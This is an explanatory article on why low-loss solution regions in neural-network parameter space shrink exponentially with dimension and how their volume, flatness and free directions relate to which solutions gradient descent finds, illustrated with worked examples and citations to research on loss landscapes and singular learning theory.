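# Why solution regions shrink exponentially with dimension, and which solutions gradient descent finds

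## What are parameter space, a solution region and its volume?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine which function the network computes. Most of these are weights, which multiply the signals passing from one part of the network to the next. A toy network for reading handwritten digits may have five thousand parameters, and a small language model may have tens of millions. Training a network means searching for parameter values that make it do a task well.

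Almost all values of a neural network's parameters make it useless. The good values are a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and if each parameter has to lie within some fixed width, that fraction falls exponentially as the network gains parameters. Random guessing would almost never find good values for a large network, yet gradient descent, the standard training method, routinely does. It also finds some kinds of good network far more often than others. One proposed reason is that these kinds take up more room among the possible values, so we need to define "room" for a network.

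### A network as a point

A very small network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The two weights completely determine this network, so we can plot it as a point on a plane, with w₁ on one axis and w₂ on the other. A third weight would add a third axis. In general, a network with D parameters is a point in a space with D axes, called its parameter space. Nobody can picture this space when D is in the millions, but the formulas for distance and volume extend to it.

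Training requires a way to score the network. If there is a single training example, with input (1, 1) and right answer 1, the network's squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². With more examples, the average of the squared errors is called the training loss, or just the loss. Since every point in parameter space has a loss, people treat it as a height and speak of a loss landscape, with the low-loss networks in the valleys. Test error is the same kind of average over examples held back from training. Users want a network that generalises, which means it has low test error.

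The small network has zero loss at every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. Each point is an interpolating network, meaning one that fits every training example. These networks give the same outputs on the training data but can differ on other inputs. If the rule behind the data is to average the two inputs, the network (0.5, 0.5) computes it exactly. The network (10, −9) also outputs 1 on the input (1, 1), but it outputs 10 on (1, 0), where the right answer is 0.5.

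The same thing happens in any overparameterised network, meaning one with more parameters than the data can pin down. Each training example gives one equation for each number in the output, so N examples with q outputs give qN equations in D unknowns. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025) state in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* that, for a smooth network function and almost any training set, the networks that fit the training set exactly, if there are any, form a smooth surface of dimension D − qN. In the two-parameter example, the dimension is 2 − 1 = 1, which gives the line. A network with a million parameters and one output, trained on ten thousand examples, would have a solution surface of 990,000 dimensions. This result doesn't guarantee that solutions exist, but *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) contains a proof that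 they do for sufficiently wide feedforward networks, in which signals run one way, from input to output.

Larger networks do disagree in this way. In an experiment in *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026), ten networks with different random starting weights matched the same noiseless data but made different predictions outside its range. Typical architectures don't force a sensible answer either. Popular image networks that generalise well on real labels can also fit random ones, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) recounts. The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), in which Huang, Emam and colleagues deliberately searched for bad solutions. They trained a network on photographs of house numbers, with a second loss term that favoured wrong answers on a separate set of photographs. The network classified 100%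 of the training images correctly, but only 28.2% of the test images. Ordinary training with the same architecture and initial weights reached 100% on the training images and 97.1% on the test images.

### How training moves the point

Training starts from a random point called the initialisation. Each parameter's starting value comes from either a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve, usually centred on zero) or a uniform distribution (every value in some interval is equally likely).

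Gradient descent then repeats a single step. It computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all parameters, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. In the two-weight network, both components of the gradient equal 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1). From (0, 0), where the gradient is (−2, −2), one step with a learning rate of 1/4 lands on (0.5, 0.5), the averaging rule. From (3, 0), where the gradient is (4, 4), one step with the same learning rate lands on (2, −1), which also has zero loss but outputs 2 on the input (1, 0). Only the starting point differed between the two runs, so it determined which interpolating network gradient descent found.

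Using every training example at every step takes a lot of computation, so practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, called a mini-batch. The steps are noisier because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. The noise disappears at an interpolating network, because the error is zero on every example and therefore on every batch.

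The basin of attraction of a place in parameter space is the set of starting points from which a given training procedure ends there. For the point (0.5, 0.5) above, it is the line w₁ = w₂. The basin depends on the training procedure as well as the landscape, so changing the learning rate may change it.

### Solution regions, flat and sharp

Networks with a loss of exactly zero usually have no volume in parameter space, just as a line has no area. A small loss is good enough, so a solution region is a set of parameter settings whose loss is below a stated threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the solution region of the two-weight network is a strip about 0.14 wide along the line of zero-loss settings. Researchers choose the threshold. Huang and colleagues used 0.1, while *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) used 0.1 for most tasks and 0.01 for modular arithmetic, where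 losses are typically much smaller.

Flat and sharp minima differ in how far the solution region extends around them. (A minimum is a low point of the loss.) Small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss at a flat minimum but raise it a lot at a sharp one. Another two-weight network, an example from Chemnitz and colleagues, multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is abx. If the right answer for the input 1 is 1, the loss is (1 − ab)², and every point on the curve ab = 1 is a solution. At (1, 1), adding 0.1 to b raises the loss from 0 to 0.01. At (10, 0.1), the same change doubles the product ab and raises the loss from 0 to 1.

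The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical answers on every input, yet one is flat and the other sharp. In larger networks, multiplying one layer's weights by a number and dividing the next layer's by it can likewise change the sharpness without changing the function. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) traces this objection to using sharpness as a predictor of generalisation to Dinh and colleagues (2017), and describes measures of sharpness that others designed to be unaffected by such rescaling. Even with these measures, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that image networks trained with standard precautions against overfitting often ended in sharper minima than networks trained without them, and did better on test data. This runs against the old and fairly well supported view that flat minima generalise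 better. Flatness seems to be a useful clue to generalisation when comparing networks within one setting, but an unreliable one across settings.

### Two things called "basin"

Much of the literature uses "basin" for both a solution region and a basin of attraction. These sets differ even for a loss as simple as (1 − ab)².

If gradient descent starts at a = 2.5, b = 0.41, with a learning rate η of 1/4, the loss is already about 0.0006, so the point lies inside a solution region by any of the thresholds above. But the valley is steep there, and the first step overshoots to the far side, where the loss is about 0.003. The next step overshoots by more. Within about twenty steps the weights have left the valley and settled near (−1, −1), on the other branch of the curve. The starting point was therefore in one solution region but in the basin of attraction of another. Chemnitz and colleagues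 give the general condition that gradient descent can settle stably on a solution only if the curvature of the loss across the solution surface is no more than 2/η, which is 8 here. The curvature is about 13 near the start and 4 at (−1, −1).

Both usages can appear in one paper. Huang and colleagues describe a search landing in the "attraction basin" of a good minimum, then measure the volume of a "basin", defined as the nearby points with loss below 0.1. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) distinguish the two usages in a footnote to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word for the region within which a language model performs nearly identically.

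In general, the size of one kind of basin can't be inferred from the size of the other either. *The tentacles landscape* (Groisman, 2026) proves this for a physical model, a ring of n oscillators, each coupled to its two neighbours, which can come to rest in many different patterns. As n grows, the share of a pattern's basin of attraction that lies in the compact region around the pattern shrinks to zero. Nearly all the volume is far away, in long thin tentacles that wind between the tentacles of other basins. Earlier researchers who sampled only near the resting patterns inferred the wrong law for how basin sizes vary. Nobody has proved a matching theorem for a trained image classifier, but anyone who uses the size of a low-loss region to predict where training is likely to end up still needs an argument connecting the two.

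### Volume as a probability

The straightforward way to measure a solution region is by its ordinary volume, which is length with one parameter, area with two, and so on. For the loss (1 − ab)² and a threshold of 0.01, the region is a pair of curved strips where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If both weights must stay between −2 and 2, the strips have an area of about 0.56, which is 3.5% of the total area of 16.

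Without limits on the weights, the area is infinite, because the strips narrow as they run outwards but too slowly for the total area to be finite. Real networks have the same problem. Scherlis and Belrose give the example of a network that recognises digits. Some pixels are blank in every image they used to compare behaviour, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing the network's behaviour on those images. The region therefore extends infinitely in the direction of each of those weights.

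Their remedy is to measure a region's volume as the probability that a random draw from the initialisation distribution falls in it. With a uniform distribution over a box, this is ordinary volume divided by the volume of the box. With a Gaussian, points far from zero count for less, and the total is always finite. The volume of a region therefore depends on the distribution. If a and b each come from a standard Gaussian, the chance of landing in the two strips is about 2.7%, compared with 3.5% for the box. With the Gaussian, guess and check, which draws parameters at random until a draw fits the training data, would need about 37 draws on average.

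The target is much harder to hit in a real network than in one with two weights. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability of randomly drawing a network that behaves almost identically to the trained one at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Because such numbers are so small, researchers work with the logarithm of the volume, called the log-volume. The estimate is rough, and they say it is unclear how close their method comes to the true value. It also covers only the neighbourhood of one trained network. There must be a great many other networks elsewhere in the space that handle language equally well, but it would take an extraordinary number of them to make a lucky guess plausible.

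### What needs explaining

Training nonetheless routinely finds good networks. In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) trained two image networks from four initialisation distributions, two uniform and two Gaussian, six times each. Test accuracy averaged about 99% on handwritten digits for all four, and between 79% and 85% on small colour photographs in ten classes, where chance is 10%. Ordinary runs did not end at networks that fit the training data perfectly but do badly on test data, although such networks existed and the researchers could reach them by deliberately corrupting the training data.

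Wu and colleagues concluded that the basins of attraction of good solutions must be much larger than those of bad ones. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to a given solution, so for the procedures they tried, this conclusion nearly restates their result. It doesn't explain why the basins have those sizes. One possible explanation is the volume hypothesis, which Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) define in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* as the idea that well-generalising networks fill most of the low-loss space. Another is that gradient descent has an implicit bias, a tendency to reach some equally well-fitting solutions rather than others because of the procedure and not because of their volume.

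In at least one simple setting, volume alone does not predict which solution gradient descent finds. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) studied linear classifiers, which separate two classes of points with a flat boundary, when the dimensions far outnumber the training examples. They proved that all but an exponentially small fraction of the interpolating classifiers perform about equally well on new data. Gradient descent did better than this typical performance over a large range of settings, so the classifiers it found there belonged to the exponentially small fraction.

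## Why does a region of fixed width shrink exponentially as dimensions are added?

Simple multiplication explains why guess and check fails on large networks. Suppose that each parameter can take any value from 0 to 1, and that a network works only if each of its d parameters lies in a particular interval of width w. A random draw puts one parameter in its interval with probability w. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and all d parameters land in their intervals with probability

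w × w × … × w = w^d

The working networks form a box with sides of length w, so w^d is also the fraction of the space that the box fills. If w is 0.1, the fraction is 1 in 100 for two parameters, 1 in ten billion for ten, and 1 in 10^1000 for a thousand. The decline is exponential because each new parameter multiplies the fraction by the same number, w.

The rule also works for Gaussian initialisation if w is the probability of landing in the interval instead of the interval's width. One parameter falls within one standard deviation of the mean about 68% of the time, but the chance that a thousand parameters all do is about 1 in 10^166.

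The rule assumes that the region is a box and that every new parameter has to meet a requirement of its own. The second assumption fails in the two-weight network with solutions along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, where the data constrain only one direction. *Position* (2026) recounts that trained networks have many directions in which the loss barely curves. Adding a direction that doesn't affect behaviour doesn't shrink the region, so d should count only the constrained directions, meaning those in which a small move changes what the network does.

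### Why a ball shrinks even faster than a box

In a box, each parameter can use its whole interval whatever the others do. Errors in a real network usually add up, so being slightly off in many parameters can be as bad as being far off in one. The simplest region with this property is a ball, where the squared deviations from the centre must sum to no more than r². The volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions is

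V = π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1)

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions. For even d, Γ(d/2 + 1) is the factorial of d/2. The formula gives πr² in two dimensions and (4/3)πr³ in three.

The smallest cube that holds the ball has sides of length 2r and a volume of (2r)^d. Dividing the ball's volume by the cube's cancels r and gives the fraction of the cube that the ball fills. The table compares this fraction with the fraction filled by a box one-tenth as wide as the cube. The last column gives the width of a box with the same volume as the ball, as a fraction of the cube's width.

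| Dimensions | Box with w = 0.1 | Largest ball that fits | Width of an equally large box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 10^-10 | 0.0025 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 10^-20 | 2.5 × 10^-8 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 10^-100 | 1.9 × 10^-70 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 10^-1000 | 2.9 × 10^-1187 | 0.065 |

The ball touches every face of the cube in every dimension, yet by a thousand dimensions its volume is far smaller than the box's. Wegner (2021) proves in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* that going from d − 2 to d dimensions multiplies the volume of a ball of radius 1 by 2π/d. The same step multiplies the volume of its cube by 4, so the ball's share of the cube changes by a factor of π/(2d). This factor falls from 0.16 at d = 10 to 0.016 at d = 100, which means the ball loses a larger proportion of its share at each step, while the box always loses the same proportion.

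A point lies in a ball of radius 1 only if the squares of its coordinates add up to at most 1, however many coordinates there are. If each coordinate is a random number between −1 and 1, its square averages 1/3, so a hundred squares add up to about 33. To lie in the ball, the point needs nearly all of its hundred coordinates to be within about 0.1 of zero. *High Dimensional Space Oddity* (Bar and Pozdnyakov, 2024) credits the general principle to the mathematician Michel Talagrand. The law of large numbers, by which averages of many independent quantities approach a fixed value, is also a fact about the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, known as the concentration of measure.

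People often say that the volume of a high-dimensional cube is "in the corners". Hayes (2011) gives the counting argument for this in *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension*. The largest ball that fits inside the cube touches the centre of each face but doesn't reach into the corners, and a 100-dimensional cube has 200 faces but 2^100 corners. If the ball has radius 1, the line between opposite corners of that cube is 20 units long, and only a tenth of it lies inside the ball.

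"Corner" here means everything outside the ball. Cook points out in *Is most volume in the corners or not?* that the share of the volume near an actual vertex goes to zero as d grows. A point near a vertex must have every coordinate close to −1 or 1. If "close" means in the outer half of the range, the w^d rule gives a share of 1 in 2^d. A typical point has some large coordinates and some small ones, so it is neither in the ball nor near a vertex.

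Hayes also tabulated the volume of a ball of radius 1, which rises to about 5.26 in five dimensions and then falls to 0.0258 in twenty. The peak is less meaningful than it looks, because an area and a volume have different units. Hayes used a cube with sides of length 1 as the standard in every dimension, and a reader's letter in American Scientist's *Multidimensional Mind Benders* (2012) questioned that choice. Comparing two regions in the same space avoids the problem, and this is the relevant comparison for neural networks.

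### How small differences in width compound

A solution region is usually much wider in some directions than in others. Near a minimum, the loss is often roughly quadratic. If we measure positions along suitable axes, its height above the minimum is

L = ½(h₁x₁² + h₂x₂² + … + h_d x_d²)

where hᵢ is the curvature along axis i. The region where L is at most c is then an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by a different amount along each axis. It extends a distance rᵢ = √(2c/hᵢ) from the centre along axis i, so a quarter of the curvature means twice the width. Stretching a shape along one axis multiplies its volume by the same amount, which gives

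volume = (volume of the ball of radius 1) × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_d

log-volume = (a constant for each d) + log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log r_d

The constant cancels when we compare two ellipsoids in the same space. The logarithm of their volume ratio is then a sum with one term per axis, so a small difference on every axis adds up to a large one. Suppose one region is 1% narrower than another on each of a million axes. The base-10 logarithm of 0.99 is about −0.004365, and a million times this is about −4,365, so the narrower region's volume is smaller by a factor of about 10^4365.

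Fan and colleagues note that in d dimensions, a minimum twice as wide as another on every axis has 2^d times the volume. For a million axes, that factor is about 10^301,030. Huang and colleagues make the same point about pictures of loss landscapes, where good and bad minima may look similar in width. The chance that a random search hits a region depends on its volume, so a difference in width that is barely visible in a two-dimensional slice can determine which minimum the search is likely to find.

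One very narrow direction matters much less than a slight narrowing across many directions. Suppose region A is a million times narrower than region B on one axis, but B is 1% narrower than A on the other 999,999. Relative to B, A's volume loses a factor of 10^6 on the first axis and gains a factor of about 10^4365 on the rest, so A is larger by a factor of about 10^4359. A measure of sharpness based only on the steepest direction would wrongly rank A as smaller. Scherlis and Belrose express the rule in terms of the geometric mean of the radii, which is the d-th root of their product.

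The differences compound like this only if most of them favour the same region. Suppose we start with two identical regions and, for each of a million axes, flip a coin to decide whether to multiply or divide the second region's width by 1.01. Most of the changes cancel, and the typical difference in log-volume grows with the square root of the number of axes. One region typically ends up about 20,000 times larger than the other, instead of thousands of orders of magnitude larger. High dimension alone is therefore not enough for an argument from volume. We also need a reason why one kind of solution is wider on average.

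The product rule also partly answers the objection that rescaling a network can change its sharpness without changing its outputs. In the network with output abx, the rescaling that takes (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) stretches the surrounding region tenfold along one axis and squeezes it tenfold along the other, so its area stays the same. Fan and colleagues give a similar example in which rescaling leaves the volume unchanged. The stretching and squeezing cancel exactly only when the two layers have the same number of weights. If we double 10,000 weights in one layer and halve 1,000 in the next, the region's volume grows by a factor of 2^9000 although the function is unchanged.

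### Why most of a ball is near its surface

Shrinking a d-dimensional shape by 1% in every direction multiplies its volume by 0.99^d. In a ball, the outer layer that takes up 1% of the radius therefore contains 1 − 0.99^d of the volume, which is 2% in two dimensions and 99.996% in a thousand. Wegner proves that an outer layer taking up a fraction ε of the radius contains at least 1 − e^(−εd) of the volume.

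The same thing happens in a solution region. If the loss is quadratic in 1,000 constrained directions, half of the region's volume has a loss within 0.14% of the threshold. A network found by guess and check with a threshold of 0.1 would therefore tend to have a loss just below 0.1, whereas gradient descent can keep reducing the loss far below that. A fair comparison has to account for this difference.

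Most points near the surface are still close to zero on any one axis. Another theorem in Wegner's notes implies that, in a ball of radius 1 with a million dimensions, any given coordinate is between −0.004 and 0.004 for at least 99.98% of the volume. A point can still be far from the centre because its distance combines a million small displacements.

Drawings are a poor guide to such spaces. Bar and Pozdnyakov describe a cube with sides of length 4 that contains 2^d balls of radius 1, one in each corner, and another ball in the middle that touches them all. The centres of the corner balls are √d from the centre of the cube, so the middle ball has a radius of √d − 1. This radius is about 0.41 in two dimensions. In nine dimensions it is 2, so the ball reaches the walls of the cube, and in more than nine the ball sticks out through them.

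### Where a random initialisation lands

Almost no networks drawn from a Gaussian initialisation are near the origin, the point where every parameter is zero, even though the probability density is highest there.

Suppose we draw each of d parameters from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each squared parameter averages σ², so their sum averages dσ². The fluctuations largely cancel when d is large, and the distance from the origin is close to

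σ√d

Wegner reports a simulation with σ = 1 and a million dimensions, in which 100 draws had an average distance from the origin of 1000.03, with a variance of 0.44. The points lie in a thin shell whose thickness does not grow with dimension. In 100 or more dimensions, at least 99% of draws have a distance from the origin within 10 units of √d.

The density is lower in the shell than at the origin by a factor of about e^(d/2), but few draws land near the origin because there is so little volume there. In a million dimensions, the chance of landing within half the usual distance of the origin is below 1 in 10^138,000. Beyond the shell, the density falls too quickly for the extra volume to make up for it.

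With σ = 0.02, a network with a million parameters starts about 20 units from the origin, even though each weight is tiny. (If layers use different values of σ, the squared distance is roughly the sum of all the weights' variances.) "Close to zero" may therefore be accurate for each weight but misleading about the network's distance from the origin. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) describes an argument that larger networks have more minima, so gradient descent is more likely to find one near its starting point, and that this solution will have a small norm (distance from the origin) because the initialisation is "close to 0". But a solution that is near the starting point, relative to σ√d, has about the same norm as the starting point. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect that training won't increase the norm much, but not that solutions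 will be near the origin.

Two random initialisations are also far from each other. They lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the origin, so by Pythagoras's theorem they are about σ√(2d) apart, 1.4 times the distance of either from the origin. The point halfway between them is only 0.71σ√d from the origin, well inside the shell, where a random draw would almost never land. Training therefore starts on a huge, thin shell, far from the origin and from the starting point of every other run.

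### Shrinking regions and growing ratios

Every region of fixed width shrinks relative to the whole space as constrained directions are added. This is easy to confuse with a separate statement about two regions, that the ratio of their volumes grows with added directions if one is consistently wider.

Suppose region A has a width of 0.10 on every axis, region B has a width of 0.09, and no networks outside these regions work. Both regions shrink exponentially as dimensions are added, but A is larger than B by a factor of (0.10/0.09)^d. This factor is 1.2 in two dimensions, 2.9 in ten and about 6 × 10^45 in a thousand. If guess and check succeeds in ten dimensions, it has found A about 74% of the time. In a thousand dimensions a success is extremely unlikely, but if one occurred it would almost certainly be in A.

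If both regions had a width of 0.10, they would shrink at the same rate, and each would account for half of the successes in any number of dimensions. Random guessing fails because solution regions are tiny, but this is true of good and bad solutions alike, so only the ratio of their sizes affects which solution is found.

The ratio has to compare all the solutions of one kind with all the solutions of another. Fan and colleagues point out that many small minima can together outweigh a few large ones. In the thousand-dimensional example, matching one A would take about 6 × 10^45 copies of B, but the number of regions can also grow exponentially with dimension. If the number of B-like regions grew by a factor of 10/9 with each new dimension, that growth would exactly cancel A's advantage. Measuring the region around one trained network can't rule this out.

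A preference based on volume leaves every solution possible but makes some far more likely. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard restriction on what a network can represent. For guess and check, the volumes alone determine how strong the preference is, but for gradient descent it also depends on how training moves through parameter space. In the strongest version of the volume hypothesis that Scherlis and Belrose describe, training favours one low-loss solution over another only because it takes up more of that space. They think this version is probably false for real networks but find weaker versions plausible.

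## Do all the dimensions count?

Counting only the constrained directions in the w^d rule can change the answer enormously. Suppose a network has a million parameters but only 100 affect its behaviour, and each of those 100 must lie in an interval covering a tenth of its range. A random draw then succeeds with probability 0.1^100, or 1 in 10^100. If all million parameters had to meet this requirement, the chance would be 1 in 10^1,000,000.

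In general, if a network has to satisfy k independent constraints, each to within a fraction t of the available range, solutions fill a fraction of roughly t^k of parameter space, whatever the total number of parameters D. Mathematicians call k the codimension of the solution surface, which is the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the surface.

A constraint usually involves many parameters. In the two-weight network whose solutions satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1, the constrained direction is a diagonal, and the free direction is at right angles to it. The argument still holds if every parameter comes from the same Gaussian centred on zero. That distribution is the same in every direction, so the component of a random draw along any one direction follows the same bell curve however many dimensions there are.

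Guess and check is still hopeless. A million-parameter network with one output and ten thousand training examples can have up to 10,000 constrained directions, and with that many, the chance of a correct guess at t = 0.1 is 1 in 10^10,000. But the exponent now depends on the solution as well as the network's size, so two solutions in the same parameter space can have different exponents.

### The learning coefficient

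We can find the exponent by tightening the loss threshold c and measuring how fast the solution region shrinks. For a quadratic loss, the region's width along a curved axis is proportional to √c, so dividing c by 100 divides that width by 10. If k directions are curved and the rest are flat, the same change divides the volume by 10^k. The volume is therefore proportional to c^(k/2).

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, generalises this to losses that are not quadratic. Near a minimum, the volume of the region whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most c scales as

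V(c) ∝ c^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Scherlis and Belrose note that λ = D/2 when the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has full rank. At a minimum of the loss, this means that the loss curves upwards in every direction. A million-parameter network would then have a learning coefficient of 500,000. If the loss curved in only 100 directions and was flat in the rest, the coefficient would be 50.

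*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact learning coefficients for a network with 18 parameters that compresses six input features into two internal dimensions. One solution arranges the six features as a hexagon. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the outputs, which leaves 17 constrained directions and a learning coefficient of 8.5. Another solution arranges five features as a pentagon and ignores the sixth. The sixth feature's two weights and bias (an added constant) are then free to vary, so the learning coefficient falls to 7. The pentagon's region shrinks more slowly as the threshold tightens, but its loss is higher, at 0.069 compared with 0.048 for the hexagon.

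### A worked example with two parameters

Counting curved directions gives the wrong exponent for some losses. We can see this by comparing three losses on the square where x and y both run from −1 to 1, which has area 4.

For x² + y², both directions are curved. The points with loss at most c form a disc of radius √c, with area πc.

For x², only one direction matters. The region is a strip of width 2√c and length 2, with area 4√c.

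For x²y², the condition is that the product of x and y, ignoring signs, is at most √c. In the quarter of the square where both are positive, any y works as long as x is below √c, and beyond that y can go up to √c/x. Adding up these heights gives an area of √c + √c ln(1/√c), and the four quarters together have an area of

4√c (1 + ½ ln(1/c))

| Threshold c | Area for x² + y² | Area for x² | Area for x²y² |
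|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.004 | 0.032 |

At c = 0.0001, the region for x²y² is about 700 times as large as the disc, and at c = 0.000001 it is about 10,000 times as large. The learning coefficient is 1 for x² + y² and 1/2 for the other two. The logarithm makes x²y² larger than x², and *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives the fuller law that accounts for it:

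V(c) ≈ c^λ (−log c)^(m−1)

Here m is a whole number called the multiplicity. It is 2 for x²y² and 1 for the other losses.

Real networks can have losses like x²y². For example, a network with output abx has the loss (ab)² if the right answer for the input 1 is 0. The loss is zero whenever a or b is zero, so the solutions form two lines that cross at the origin. At the crossing, the curvature is zero in every direction, and the ellipsoid formula would wrongly give a region of infinite size. A minimum with at least one direction of zero curvature is called degenerate. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) explains that most machine-learning models have singular points of this general kind. These points take up no volume, but the geometry around them determines how learning behaves as the amount of data grows.

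### Why free directions dominate comparisons of volume

If two solutions have different learning coefficients, the ratio of their volumes grows without limit as the threshold tightens. A difference in width doesn't have this effect, because both widths shrink by the same factor.

Suppose region A has 9,900 constrained directions, region B has 10,000, and the tolerance is 0.1 for both. A is then 10^100 times as large as B. If we lower the loss threshold by a factor of 10,000, the tolerance falls to 0.001 and the ratio grows to 10^300.

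At a fixed threshold, the number of free directions does not always decide which solution has the larger volume. B would match A's volume if it were 2.3% wider in each of its constrained directions at a tolerance of 0.1, or about 7% wider at 0.001. The learning coefficient describes the limit of very small excess loss, but at the thresholds researchers use for real networks, small differences in width can still outweigh a hundred extra free directions.

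### How discarding information frees directions

Suppose that a network with one output fits all N training examples exactly, and that we move its parameters by a small amount δ. The output on example i changes by about gᵢ·δ, where gᵢ is the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters. The errors were zero before the move, so the mean squared error becomes

L ≈ [(g₁·δ)² + (g₂·δ)² + … + (g_N·δ)²] / N

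A move at right angles to every gᵢ leaves this unchanged. The number of constrained directions therefore equals the number of linearly independent gradients, those that are not combinations of the others. This number is at most N and can be much smaller.

The number of independent constraints is smaller when the network discards differences between inputs. Suppose the first part of a network has 50 parameters and turns a thousand photographs of the digit seven into the same internal values. Changing any later parameter changes the output by the same amount on all thousand photographs. Only the first 50 parameters can affect the outputs differently, so at most 51 of the thousand gradients, one per photograph, are independent. The same data could impose up to a thousand constraints on a network that kept the photographs distinct.

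The effect can be stronger in networks of rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit outputs zero on every training example, its outgoing weights don't affect the training loss. Neither do its incoming weights and bias, as long as the unit's output stays at zero on those examples. One such unit with 100 incoming weights, a bias and 10 outgoing weights gives the solution 111 free directions.

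This is a reason to expect solutions that ignore irrelevant detail to take up more room than solutions that store each example separately. But free directions can also arise without loss of information, as when a and b are rescaled in the network with output abx.

### Counting constraints with random subspaces

Researchers can estimate the number of constraints by restricting training to combinations of s random directions from the initialisation, so that the optimiser adjusts s numbers instead of D. If the solution surface is flat and has codimension k, those s numbers must satisfy k equations, which is generally possible only if s is at least k. In three dimensions, a random line (s = 1) usually misses another line (k = 2) but hits a plane (k = 1).

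Li and colleagues introduced this method in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). They found that training often succeeds once s passes a threshold far below D, and called this threshold the intrinsic dimension. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta found that fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a particular task, has a very low intrinsic dimension.

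Neither result explained where the threshold comes from. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, offered a geometric explanation and tested it on three image networks with 20,500 to 272,500 parameters. For each value of s, they trained several times, with new random directions each time, and recorded how often the network reached a given accuracy. The success rate jumped from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of s. The threshold rose when they required higher accuracy and fell when they first trained the whole network for a few steps.

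### Gordon's theorem

The explanation relies on a theorem that the mathematician Yehoram Gordon published in 1988, which concerns the chance that a random subspace misses a set of points on a sphere. The theorem measures the size of the set S by its Gaussian width:

w(S) = ½ × average of [the largest value of g·(x − y) for x and y in S]

To compute the Gaussian width of a set S, we draw random vectors g whose D components each come from a standard Gaussian, measure how far S extends in the direction of g, multiply that by the length of g, and take half the average. An n-dimensional ball of radius r has a Gaussian width of about r√n. The squared width of a ball of radius 1 is therefore about n, and for sets on a sphere of radius 1, the squared width acts as a kind of dimension.

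To apply the theorem to training, Larsen and colleagues drew a sphere of radius 1 around the starting point and projected the solution region onto it. The projection records every direction in which a straight line from the start would hit the region. A random s-dimensional subspace through the start is likely to hit the region if s + w² exceeds D, and likely to miss it if the sum is smaller. The threshold is therefore

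s* = D − w²

The projection is larger when the region is closer, just as the moon would fill more of the sky if we moved towards it. This explains why a few steps of ordinary training lowered the threshold. Gordon's theorem proves only the misses. Later mathematicians proved the hits, but only for sets that are convex on the sphere, and the solution regions of neural networks need not be convex.

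Suppose the low-loss region is an ellipsoid that extends a distance rᵢ along axis i, and its centre is a distance R from the start. Then w² is at least roughly the sum of rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²) over all axes. An axis much longer than R adds almost 1 to the sum, and a much shorter one adds almost 0. If D is 1,000, with 500 axes of length 10R and 500 of length R/10, the sum is 500, so the threshold is about 500, the number of narrow directions. Larsen and colleagues simulated a quadratic loss with half its directions wide and found that subspaces began to hit the low-loss region at about D/2, as the formula predicts.

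The threshold is much higher when the solution region is a small ball. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) calculate that it is about 99% of D for a ball whose radius is a tenth of its distance from the start. Training in a small random subspace can work only if the solution region is wide in nearly every direction.

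Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the total number of parameters matters. They simulated quadratic losses with 128 curved directions in spaces of 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 dimensions. Half the random subspaces succeeded when s was 114.5, 114.3 and 114.4, respectively. These values are below 128 because a solution only has to come within a tolerance of the minimum. The transition was also much sharper than the general theory guarantees. In 16,384 dimensions, the success rate rose from 10% to 90% as s increased by about 13, while their theorem alone allows a window of about 700 on either side of the threshold at the same confidence.

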